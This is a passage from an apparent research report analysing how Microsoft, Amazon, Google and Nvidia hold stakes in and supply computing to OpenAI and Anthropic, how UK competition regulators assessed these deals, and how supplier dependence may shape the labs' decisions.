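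Once paid in full, Nvidia's $30 billion would buy about 3.5% of OpenAI at the March valuation. Neither company has announced that Nvidia will get a board seat, special voting rights or a licence to OpenAI's models. Nvidia needs such rights less than a cloud company does, because it earns its money from chips and already learns a lot about the labs' needs as their supplier. It also has no exclusivity, since OpenAI is buying Trainium capacity and has agreed to use chips from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor. Under the AMD deal, announced in October 2025, OpenAI can instead receive a stake in its supplier, up to about 10% of AMD's shares, as it installs AMD's chips.

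Nvidia's stake in Anthropic is harder to work out. It paid $10 billion for 120.5 million shares, about 0.9% of the company, in the private sale alongside the November listing. Cape Fear Advisors suggests that this purchase fulfilled Nvidia's November 2025 pledge of up to $10 billion, but says this is its own inference.

The inference doesn't fit well with Anthropic's February round, which already included some of the Microsoft and Nvidia money. If some of that came from Nvidia, less than $10 billion of the pledge remained by November, so at least part of the November purchase must have been new money. Nvidia's total stake would then be larger than 0.9%, though probably not by much. Even the full $10 billion would have bought only 2.6% of Anthropic at February's $380 billion valuation, and later share sales would have diluted that.

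Microsoft's position in Anthropic is similar but smaller. It bought $1 billion of shares at the listing, about 0.09% of the company. It had earlier pledged up to $5 billion, which would have bought at most 1.3% at the February valuation. In return for 2025 pledges from Microsoft and Nvidia, Anthropic gave Microsoft the right to offer Claude on its cloud and agreed to work with Nvidia on adapting Claude and Nvidia's future chips to each other.

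### Anthropic's shares without votes

Anthropic's suppliers hold nonvoting stock called Class N. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it has the same economic rights as the Class A stock that public investors bought, which carries one vote a share. A separate founders' share carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, so the suppliers could not have outvoted the founders even with Class A shares.

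Class N holders can still vote where the law requires it. Anthropic is a Delaware company, and Delaware law generally lets the holders of a class vote on a charter change that would harm the rights attached to their shares. Amazon and Google hold about 3.7 billion Class N shares between them, while the other buyers in the November private sale acquired only about 0.2 billion. The two companies therefore almost certainly own a majority of the class and could together block such a change. This narrow right could help them protect their own shares, but it wouldn't let them decide when Anthropic releases a model.

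Anthropic's final prospectus listed Amazon's stake as 14.6% and Google's as 13.4%, assuming that the banks running the offering would not use their option to buy extra shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the banks had used it in full. Those 147 million extra shares reduce Amazon's stake to about 14.5% and Google's to about 13.3%.

**Amazon's 12% cap.** Amazon's convertible notes from 2023 and 2024 convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, according to Technopolis News, compared with the offer price of $83. Amazon had a strong financial reason to convert them, but they can convert only while its stake is at or below 12%. Notes representing 293 million shares converted at the listing. The remaining notes, representing 1.55 billion shares, can convert at the end of any quarter in which there is room under the cap.

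Amazon can own 14.5% despite a 12% cap, probably because the contract measures the cap against a larger number of shares, including some that Anthropic has yet to issue, such as those covered by employees' stock options. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares would be 12% of about 16.1 billion. That total falls between the 13.2 billion shares outstanding in Anthropic's final prospectus and the 18.1 billion that Cape Fear Advisors counts after adding every share that Anthropic's plans and contracts allow it to issue.

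The cap offers Anthropic little protection because Amazon could have waived it. Amazon chose not to, possibly to avoid the extra attention from auditors and regulators that a 23.6% stake could bring, but it has not explained its decision.

Google's stake in Anthropic is also limited. Under its agreement to buy shares at the listing, if the full purchase would take it above an ownership threshold, Google would buy fewer shares and put the rest of the money into a note (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). Google bought the full $10 billion of shares, so it presumably stayed below the threshold. Press reports in March 2025, based on court documents, put the limit at 15% and said Google had no votes, board seat or observer seat. If the limit is still 15%, Google has little room to buy more.

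### What changed when Anthropic listed

The listing turned Amazon's preferred shares and some of its notes into Class N stock. Preferred shareholders normally lose their vetoes and their priority over common shareholders when their shares become common stock, so Amazon probably has fewer formal shareholder rights than before, although its shares are worth far more.

The suppliers can also sell their shares more easily. Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when the owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a supplier that can't vote its shares can still offer a buyer voting rights. Cape Fear Advisors found that the seven companies in the private sale did not sign the usual agreements to hold their new shares for a set period after the listing, though securities law still restricts how soon they can sell on the open market. A large sale by Google or Nvidia could lower Anthropic's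 share price and make its next fundraising more expensive, which gives shareholders without votes some influence.

Anthropic now has to publish its accounts every quarter, so a cloud company gains less from access to its financial results than it did at the time of the FTC study. Other information is still private, but customers who buy Claude through a cloud marketplace give the cloud company what Anthropic calls "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic also warned investors that cloud providers might use what they learn about its operations in their own competing products. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue comes through these marketplaces, so Google can see much of what businesses pay for a competitor to Gemini.

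The suppliers' financing contracts continued after Anthropic's listing. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, writes that these contracts govern when Anthropic can draw money, which deliveries unlock it and what happens if rent goes unpaid. AMD, for example, agreed in July to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as AMD's chips reached delivery and deployment milestones. It paid half at the listing, and the rest still depends on those milestones. Anthropic would lose some of AMD's investment if it decided not to install the chips. Zinner adds that having such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

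The contracts that Anthropic published with its registration statement omit some of the terms needed to judge how strong these rights are. According to Rijo, the redactions include the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, the capacity units tied to Amazon's, the price of chips and several conversion prices. US rules allow a company to withhold terms that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors. But outsiders would need the revenue targets to judge Google's leverage, because easy targets would give Google almost none.

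### The relationships compared

In the table, "press" marks a term known only from press reports, and "redacted" marks one the companies blacked out in public filings. "Not disclosed" means the companies have not announced the term, so it may or may not exist. The stakes in OpenAI, except Microsoft's, are estimates based on the March 2026 valuation.

| Investor and lab | Stake | Votes and board | Exclusivity | Technology and products | End date |
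| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft in OpenAI | About 27% in October 2025; about 23% after March 2026 if it bought few new shares | Voting terms not disclosed; gave up its observer seat in 2024 | None on computing since October 2025 or on sales since April 2026; products normally reach Azure first | Licence to models and products; share of revenue (20%, press) | Licence 2032; revenue share 2030 |
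| Amazon in OpenAI | 1.8% paid for; 5.9% if it invests everything | Not disclosed | Only outside cloud to distribute Frontier | Customised models; OpenAI uses Trainium | Cloud expansion runs eight years; unpaid investment lapses after 2028; earlier termination events redacted |
| Nvidia in OpenAI | 3.5% once fully paid | Not disclosed | None known | Chip supply; no licence disclosed | Not disclosed |
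| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.5%; notes could raise it to about 23%; 12% cap on conversion | No ordinary votes; no board seat (press) | None; Anthropic also uses other clouds and chips | Sells Claude; works with Anthropic on Trainium; capacity units behind its funding redacted | Cloud contract April 2036 |
| Google in Anthropic | 13.3%; limit of 15% (press) | No ordinary votes; no board or observer seat (press) | None; Anthropic also uses other clouds and chips | Sells Claude; supplies its own chips; revenue targets behind its funding redacted | Cloud contract July 2033 |
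| Microsoft in Anthropic | 0.09% bought at the listing, plus earlier shares of undisclosed number | No ordinary votes on the shares bought at the listing; board rights not disclosed | None known | Sells Claude | Cloud contract June 2033 |
| Nvidia in Anthropic | 0.9% bought at the listing, plus any earlier shares | No ordinary votes on the shares bought at the listing; board rights not disclosed | None known | Joint work on chips and models | Not disclosed |

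## When does a minority stake count as control in competition law?

No cloud company or chip maker owns a majority of OpenAI or Anthropic, but competition regulators can treat a smaller stake as a merger. The European Union, like many other jurisdictions, requires the buyer to have gained "decisive influence" over the company, while the UK requires only "material influence". Willkie's *Government proposes reset of the UK's competition regime* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the UK test generally covers any purchase of 25% or more, and smaller ones when the buyer also gets something like a board seat. Both tests differ from the accounting test of "significant influence", which determines whether Microsoft must record a share of OpenAI's losses.

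Between 2023 and 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined five deals between large technology companies and AI developers. It published its reasoning, with confidential passages blacked out.

### How the UK tests work

UK law recognises three levels of control, which the CMA sets out in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025):

- **Material influence:** the investor can significantly affect the company's commercial policy, for example by vetoing a plan.
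- **De facto control:** the investor can decide that policy, even without a majority of the votes.
- **A controlling interest:** the investor has outright legal control.

Commercial policy means the company's strategy and its behaviour in the market. The CMA can review a deal that gives an investor any of these levels of control for the first time, or that moves the investor up a level.

An investor can gain influence without votes or a board seat, so the CMA also considers loans, the investor's expertise and supply contracts. A computing contract counts if a lab depends on it so heavily that the supplier can sway the lab's commercial policy. The CMA may ask whether a company would avoid a strategy because it expected a conflict with the investor. This test could cover a lab that drops a product its cloud provider would dislike, even if the provider never objected.

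The CMA applied this approach to Microsoft's partnership with the French lab Mistral in 2024 and found no material influence. Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control* lists the reasons. Microsoft's loan could convert into less than 1% of Mistral, Microsoft had no board seat or special veto, and Mistral was not locked into using Microsoft's computing.

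The CMA can review a deal that gives an investor influence over a company only if the company's UK turnover exceeds a threshold, which was £70 million in the Anthropic cases, or the investor and the company together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. The CMA has four months to refer a completed deal for an in-depth investigation, counted from the deal or from when the important facts became public, whichever is later.

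| Deal | Decision | Influence or control | Turnover and share of supply | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and Inflection | 4 September 2024 | Microsoft took over at least part of the business | Share of supply met | A merger, which the CMA cleared |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Not decided | Neither met | Not reviewable |
| Google and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No material influence | Turnover not met; share of supply not decided | Not reviewable |
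| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no de facto control | Not decided | Not reviewable |

Of these four decisions, only the Inflection decision assessed whether the deal harmed competition. TechRadar's headline *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* is therefore misleading. The CMA decided that it had no power to review the partnership, and said that this was not a finding that the partnership raised no competition concerns.

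### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

The CMA's case on Amazon ended because the deal did not meet the size thresholds for merger review. According to the CMA's decision in *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Amazon had invested $4 billion in convertible notes by the time of the decision and become Anthropic's main cloud provider. It could also consult with Anthropic's managers and advise them on significant business issues. The FTC staff report described rights of this kind without naming the holders, but the CMA's decisions show that both Amazon and Google had them.

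Amazon also had the right to hear first about any potential change of control at Anthropic, so that it could make a counteroffer. The CMA redacted this right from its full decision but not from its separate summary. The right could discourage other bidders, who would know that Amazon had a chance to outbid them, but it does not let Amazon veto a deal.

The CMA said that the cloud contract and the consultation rights could in principle contribute to material influence, but it did not decide whether they did, because the deal met neither the turnover test nor the share-of-supply test. Anthropic's UK turnover had not exceeded £70 million in its last financial year, and the CMA tried several measures of the two companies' share of supply without finding one that met the test. The decision is therefore not evidence for or against Anthropic's independence from Amazon.

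The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) concludes that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google held nonvoting shares, had no board rights and supplied computing without exclusivity. Other investors in Anthropic had the same or similar consultation rights, and their interests did not necessarily match Google's. The CMA also reviewed a large number of internal documents, which showed frequent but mostly technical contact between the companies. It found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests when setting its commercial policy.

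This is good evidence that Google was not directing Anthropic in 2024, but weaker evidence of what Google could have done in a dispute. The CMA gave weight to Anthropic's purchases of computing from Amazon, but a second supplier protects Anthropic from Google only if Amazon can replace Google's chips in time. In the published decision, the CMA does not discuss how long that would take, and it blacked out the share of computing that each company supplied.

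The case also shows how easily a regulator can miss important terms. Google's consultation rights were in a side letter first signed in October 2022, but the CMA didn't learn of them until April 2024, through its inquiry into Amazon.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019, and the CMA agreed. By then it was too late to review the partnership on that basis. In 2019 the CMA's staff had seen no reason to investigate, because the AI industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note in February 2023, after investing another $10 billion, and the CMA concluded that Microsoft's level of influence had probably not changed.

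The CMA could therefore act only if Microsoft had moved up to de facto control. It began looking into this in December 2023, after Microsoft supported Sam Altman's return as OpenAI's chief executive. It concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of those events.

The rest of the decision covers three sources of influence:

- **Money and governance.** Microsoft had few formal rights. Its early contracts had allowed it to appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit, but it never did. Still, the CMA found that Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence. That position had weakened by October 2024, when OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, including more than $1 billion from the investment firm Thrive Capital, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit line with banks.
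- **Computing.** As the exclusive supplier, Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI. Changes to the contract in January 2025 weakened this hold and let OpenAI build data centres with other partners, but Microsoft kept its exclusivity over computing for OpenAI's API.
- **Technology and sales.** Microsoft had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, and the contracts restricted how OpenAI could sell its products. But OpenAI chose which models to develop and had made some commercial deals independently.

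The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" but could not determine OpenAI's commercial policy. It relied particularly on recent changes that had reduced OpenAI's need for Microsoft's computing. A decision a few months earlier would have been harder to predict, because Microsoft was still the exclusive supplier. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut*, another law firm's analysis, says the inquiry lasted 15 months and may have influenced the changes. If so, the CMA helped reduce Microsoft's influence over OpenAI without establishing that it had jurisdiction over the deal.

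OpenAI's evidence also changed during the inquiry. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position on five "critical inputs", which the CMA redacted, and gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. OpenAI may have become more candid, but it was also discussing a restructuring with Microsoft and stood to gain from a regulator's attention. The CMA was right to check both companies' statements against their internal documents.

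Critics suspected political pressure. Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove told the BBC that big technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead* recounts that the government replaced the CMA's chair in early 2025 while pressing the regulator to do more for growth, so the suspicion has some basis. But the CMA based its decision on the January contract changes, and no public evidence shows that politics altered the result.

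TechRadar also noted that the decision came a day after the inquiry's launch, but this was only the formal launch, on 4 March. The CMA had asked for comments in December 2023, according to the timetable in its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), and it had been collecting documents for more than a year.

### How hiring Inflection's staff became a merger

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, a small AI lab, including two of its founders, and obtained a nonexclusive licence to its technology. Although Microsoft hadn't bought the company, the CMA treated the arrangement as a merger in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024).

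According to the CMA's summary of that decision, an acquired business need not be a legal entity. A team and its know-how can be enough if they allow the activity to continue under a new owner. Inflection's former staff could continue their product plans at Microsoft, so the CMA found that Microsoft had acquired at least part of Inflection's business.

Microsoft's deal with Inflection met the share-of-supply test because the CMA counted ChatGPT in Microsoft's share, on the grounds that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. The combined share of visits to chatbot websites in the UK in February 2024 exceeded 25%, and Inflection added at most five percentage points. The CMA then cleared the merger because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few users and competitors could easily copy its features.

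Microsoft's influence over OpenAI was thus strong enough for ChatGPT to count as a Microsoft product in the Inflection case, but not to bring the OpenAI partnership under review. The two outcomes are legally consistent because the Inflection deal was new, whereas the CMA had missed the time limit for reviewing the influence Microsoft gained over OpenAI in 2019. As a result, the CMA gave a full competition review to Microsoft's hiring of about one lab's worth of people, but not to its investment of more than $13 billion in a far more important lab.

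### Would the same deals escape today?

Anthropic is now large enough to meet the UK turnover test, even though the threshold rose to £100 million in January 2025. That is about $126 million at the exchange rate in the CMA's Google decision. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so it would pass the threshold if UK customers supplied about 0.75% of that amount. A new review of Amazon would almost certainly depend on its influence over Anthropic, the question the CMA left open in 2024.

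That could make Amazon harder to review than Google. If Amazon already had material influence in 2024, the CMA would probably now have to show that this influence had risen to de facto control, as it tried to do with Microsoft. Google had no material influence in November 2024, so any later purchase that gave it material influence could count as a new merger. For example, if Google's $10 billion purchase alongside Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 did so, the four months would run until about 19 March 2027.

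It isn't obvious that the purchase did. Google's shares still carry no ordinary votes, and Anthropic has enough cash to depend less on Google's money than it did in 2024. But Anthropic's contract to buy at least $121.3 billion of computing from Google gives the CMA much more to examine than the nonexclusive arrangement it saw then.

Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring. That was above the 25% mark the UK usually uses for material influence, but Microsoft already had such influence. De facto control seems less likely than it did in March 2025, because OpenAI can now buy computing from anyone and sell its products on any cloud. Those freedoms also reduce the risk that Microsoft might restrict rival cloud and software companies' access to OpenAI's models, which was the CMA's main concern.

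Amazon will own less than 6% of OpenAI even if it invests its full $50 billion. A finding of material influence would have to rely mainly on Amazon's contracts with OpenAI, including its right to be the only outside cloud provider distributing OpenAI's Frontier platform. OpenAI would have a good counterargument, since it has five cloud providers.

### Proposed changes to the UK tests

The UK government consulted in early 2026 on replacing the CMA's open-ended tests with fixed lists, under the title *Refining our competition regime*. A&O Shearman's *UK antitrust regime set for further reform as government pushes growth agenda* gives the proposed factors for material influence and de facto control:

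- a shareholding or voting stake above a threshold, such as 15%, or a smaller one combined with other factors
- the right to appoint or sit among the directors
- special votes or vetoes over strategic decisions
- access to confidential strategic information
- commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements

The last two factors would still let the CMA review most of the labs' deals. Google's 13.3% stake in Anthropic is below 15%, but the CMA could consider it together with the cloud contract or with confidential information that Google receives. However, the CMA could no longer add a new factor when companies devise a new kind of deal.

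The proposals would also let the CMA measure share of supply only by criteria such as value, quantity, capacity and number of workers. It could probably still defend website visits, which it used in the Inflection case, as a measure of quantity.

The CMA's *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation* response supports the vast majority of the proposed reforms. In May 2026 the UK government included a Competition Reform Bill in its legislative programme. Norton Rose Fulbright expected the new lists to make little practical difference.

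Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm, argued that the CMA had stretched its tests to reach deals with little connection to the UK. UK Private Capital, the investors' trade body, wanted the government to go further and consider the "decisive influence" test instead. That test would make the rules more predictable, but it would probably exclude arrangements like Microsoft's with OpenAI from review at the outset. The CMA found that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy but not determine it.

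The European Commission's 2026 draft merger guidelines give more weight to a deal's efficiencies, according to Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*. This change could help a cloud company defend a deal that qualifies as a merger, but it would not by itself bring more minority stakes under review.

### Do the tests miss dependence on a supplier?

The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 (2024) argued in a submission to the CMA that big technology companies had "carefully structured deals to avoid scrutiny". It wanted the CMA to investigate three AI partnerships fully and undo them if they reduced competition.

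The features it objected to, nonvoting shares and the lack of a board seat, do make review harder, and both counted in Google's favour. But they also limit an investor's power, so a company that accepts them to avoid a merger review gives up real influence. The objection is stronger when the investor is a supplier that the lab can't easily leave, because such a supplier doesn't need the votes it gives up.

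UK law allows the CMA to consider a lab's dependence on an investor through supply contracts, but the tests still have gaps. A cloud company can invest while a lab is too small to review, as Microsoft did in 2019, and the time limit for a review will have passed by the time the lab becomes important. Merger law also requires a change in control. If a lab already relies on Nvidia's chips when Nvidia buys shares in it, the purchase may add little to that reliance, however serious it is.

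A lab can also be free of control in this legal sense without being independent as defined at the start. It may set its own commercial policy in normal times but be unable to replace its computing capacity after a serious disagreement. The CMA's finding that Microsoft did not control OpenAI therefore does not rule out that OpenAI gave way to Microsoft on matters Microsoft cared about.

ARTICLE 19 suggested using the UK's Competition Act 1998, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition, whoever owns the companies. A regulator could use it against an exclusivity clause without proving that the supplier controls the lab, but it would have to show that the clause harms competition. That would be hard for contracts like Anthropic's, which leave the lab free to use other clouds.

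Defenders of the investments reply that blocking them would leave labs with fewer sources of money. The CMA accepted that partnerships can give developers scarce computing power and bring their models to market faster. This argument is strongest for the early deals and for OpenAI's March 2026 round, in which Amazon and Nvidia promised most of the money. It is weaker for Anthropic's May round, because the investment firms that led the round might have covered much of the hyperscalers' share. Losing a $15 billion investment would also matter less to Anthropic than losing access to the investor's data centres.

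Forcing an existing investor to sell would be more disruptive than stopping a new purchase. In the US search case against Google, the Justice Department first sought to make Google give up its AI stakes, then dropped the demand.

A regulator can also leave the investment in place and require changes to the contract. Microsoft remained OpenAI's largest investor after loosening its exclusivity over OpenAI's computing in January 2025, and OpenAI later raised far more from others. Norton Rose Fulbright notes that the CMA has become more willing to accept promises about conduct, although it still prefers structural remedies such as selling a business. The firm adds that the bill would allow more time to agree remedies early in a review. A promise to let a lab buy computing elsewhere would not reduce the lab's funding, but the CMA can demand one under merger law only after establishing that the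 investment is a merger.

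## Have investors influenced what the labs decided?

A supplier can influence a lab without having legal control over it, because the lab suffers if its computing arrives late or stops. The supplier's influence depends largely on how soon the lab could get the same computing elsewhere.

### How a supplier without votes can have power

The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in 1962 that one party has power over another to the extent that the other depends on it. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied this idea to companies in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the founding book of resource dependence theory. In their account, a company depends more on a supplier when the resource is important, when the supplier is free to decide who gets it, and when there are few other sources. Computing is important to a lab because it affects both how well the current model runs and how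 good the next one will be, as Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) points out.

Investors can also come to depend on the labs. Microsoft couldn't build separate supercomputers for OpenAI and itself, so it diverted scarce chips from its own AI teams. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reports. In a 2022 email, he had written that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft for the software on its personal computers, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business.

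Economists call a related problem hold-up, which Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian described in 1978. Suppose a lab spends a year rewriting its training software for Amazon's Trainium chips. Switching to another supplier would then waste that work, so Amazon could ask for a higher price or a favour, up to roughly what leaving would cost the lab. A long contract can fix the price, but it leaves some things open, such as which customer gets a new chip first. Amazon has the same problem in reverse, because few other customers could quickly fill a data centre of Trainium chips that it built for Anthropic. Anthropic's minimum payments protect Amazon against that risk.

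Suppose a supplier wants a lab to drop a product that competes with its own, which would cost the lab $6 billion. If the lab refuses, the supplier might stop renting it chips. The lab earns $2 billion a month from its computing after paying for it. Replacement chips would arrive steadily over the switching time, so on average the lab would be missing half of the lost capacity. Moving all its work to new chips would cost $5 billion, and moving part of it would cost proportionately less. The cost of a cutoff is then

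*s* × (*V* × *T* ÷ 2 + *K*)

where *s* is the supplier's share of the lab's computing, *V* is the monthly profit, *T* is the switching time in months and *K* is the cost of moving everything. The lab should refuse if this cost, multiplied by the chance of a cutoff, is less than $6 billion.

| Supplier's share | Switching time | Lost profit | Cost of moving | Total | Refuse if the chance of a cutoff is |
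| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 12 months | $9.6bn | $4.0bn | $13.6bn | Below 44% |
| 30% | 12 months | $3.6bn | $1.5bn | $5.1bn | Anything, even 100% |
| 80% | 3 months | $2.4bn | $4.0bn | $6.4bn | Below 94% |
| 30% | 24 months | $7.2bn | $1.5bn | $8.7bn | Below 69% |

If switching takes a year, the lab can safely defy a supplier that provides 30% of its chips but has to take a threat from one that provides 80% seriously. An 80% supplier that the lab can replace in three months, though, has less power than a 30% supplier that takes two years to replace. The formula probably understates the effect of a large share, because a lab that lost 30% of its chips could cut back on free users and experiments, while one that lost 80% might lose business customers for good.

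The supplier would also lose money from a cutoff. If it owned 14% of the lab, its part of the $13.6 billion loss would be about $1.9 billion, and it might also have an idle data centre. A late delivery would put pressure on the lab at a lower cost to the supplier. If the supplier gave a tenth of the lab's capacity to another customer for three months, the lab would lose $600 million and the supplier would lose about $84 million through its shares. The lab might then give way on anything worth less than $600 million to it, and outsiders would see only a delay.

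Cloud companies think about how to ration chips. An employee of one company in the FTC study complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips and hoarding them. But the FTC staff did not report that any cloud company had limited a partner lab's access to computing to win a dispute with it.

### Microsoft and Sam Altman's return

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 without consulting Microsoft. Nadella wanted OpenAI's staff to keep working, preferably under Altman, and to stay away from competitors. He testified, according to Courthouse News, that he tried to hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to stop them from starting a new company or joining Google or Elon Musk's xAI.

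Microsoft's strongest means of influence was its ability to hire OpenAI's staff. Within a day, its executives began preparing to take on OpenAI's leaders and much of its staff, according to The American Bazaar. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow them unless the board resigned. The offer was credible because Microsoft owned the data centres. Microsoft also had access to the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, The Information reported, and could have recreated much of OpenAI's software.

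Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. Meyer (2023) called the outcome "pretty ideal for Microsoft" in his headline.

Microsoft also had a say in who replaced the directors. According to court exhibits reported by GeekWire, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, in a text thread with Altman and Nadella. Nadella objected to Greene and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board, but Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, joined later. Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it.

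People who were involved still disagree about how much Microsoft mattered. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, testified that Microsoft was a critical but indirect player, according to California Insider. Nadella said he had wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees". The UK's CMA concluded that Microsoft had influenced the events without driving them. OpenAI's employees had their own reasons to want Altman back. One was that his dismissal had put at risk a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion.

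Microsoft's offer probably made the employees' threat much more powerful, because hardly anyone else could have hired 700 people and given them enough chips to continue their work. But OpenAI's staff and management wanted the same result as Microsoft, so these events don't show whether Microsoft could have imposed a decision that staff and management opposed.

Nadella also wanted to prevent another shock, saying "Surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). This led to Microsoft's short-lived observer seat on OpenAI's board. Microsoft said it gave up the seat because it was confident in the new board, though regulators' interest in the partnership is another likely reason. No public account describes a decision that the observer changed.

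### Windsurf and the end of Microsoft's exclusivity

In spring 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy Windsurf, an AI coding startup, for about $3 billion. Microsoft, which sells a competing coding tool, GitHub Copilot, had a contractual right to OpenAI's technology. According to press reports, OpenAI didn't want Microsoft to get Windsurf's technology, but Microsoft wouldn't give up its rights. OpenAI's exclusive negotiating period ended in July without a purchase. Google then paid about $2.4 billion to license the technology and hire Windsurf's chief executive and some of his staff.

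Microsoft's influence came from a contract it had signed years earlier, and it only had to refuse a waiver. It may not have wanted the Windsurf purchase to fail, since the deal would have given it access to Windsurf's technology. The companies have not fully explained publicly what happened, so other problems may have contributed to the failure.

Anthropic's treatment of the same startup, Windsurf, is a clearer example of supplier power, because Anthropic didn't need a vote at Windsurf to act. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of the startup's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

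Microsoft and OpenAI were also arguing about much larger matters. Microsoft wanted to keep its rights to OpenAI's technology, its share of revenue and its position as OpenAI's cloud provider. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, and SoftBank could cut a $40 billion funding deal to $20 billion if the restructuring wasn't finished by the end of 2025. A delay would have hurt OpenAI more than Microsoft. But OpenAI could threaten to declare that it had reached artificial general intelligence, and according to press reports, its executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour.

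In October 2025 OpenAI gained the freedom to buy computing elsewhere in exchange for a $250 billion commitment to Azure. Microsoft kept exclusive rights over some sales, which led to another dispute after Amazon and OpenAI announced their partnership in February 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026) said Microsoft thought the plan to sell OpenAI's Frontier platform through Amazon might break its contract. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times, "We will sue them if they breach it", as quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal* (2026).

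Microsoft gave up that exclusivity less than six weeks later, in the April 2026 amendment. At the same time, Microsoft (2026) announced that it would stop paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. According to GeekWire, The Information reported that the cap on OpenAI's payments to Microsoft was $38 billion.

It is unclear whether the threat to sue won Microsoft better financial terms or whether Microsoft gave up a right that it doubted it could enforce. The exclusivity did hurt OpenAI while it lasted. In an April memo that Index.vn quotes, OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, complained that the Microsoft partnership limited the company's access to business customers. OpenAI took more than two years to go from having an exclusive cloud provider to selling everywhere. It did so through a series of expensive trades with Microsoft, and it could offer more in them as other investors and suppliers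 became available.

### Anthropic and Nvidia on chip exports

Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, and Anthropic has campaigned for strict US limits on such sales. In an April 2025 statement supporting the limits, Anthropic said smugglers had hidden chips in fake pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia publicly accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales".

In November 2025 Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Nvidia had leverage if it wanted Anthropic to soften its position on chip sales to China, because it had not yet paid the money and Anthropic was about to use more Nvidia chips. Two months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticised the US decision to allow sales of more advanced Nvidia chips to China and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

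Nvidia doesn't seem to have punished Anthropic for this, and it bought $10 billion of Anthropic's shares when the company listed in November 2026. Outsiders can't know whether Anthropic lobbied less energetically in private, but a lab trying to please Nvidia would have been very unlikely to make that comparison.

Anthropic could take this position more easily than OpenAI could have, because it also trains on Amazon's and Google's chips. Press reports in late 2025 said Amazon and Microsoft supported a bill that would have made chip makers serve American customers before exporting to China. Anthropic was therefore opposing one investor, Nvidia, on an issue where two others partly agreed with it.

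### The dispute with the US Defense Department

Investors' private advice became public in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for every lawful purpose. It wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*, officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its products. They also threatened to name the company a supply-chain risk, which would prevent military suppliers from using Claude.

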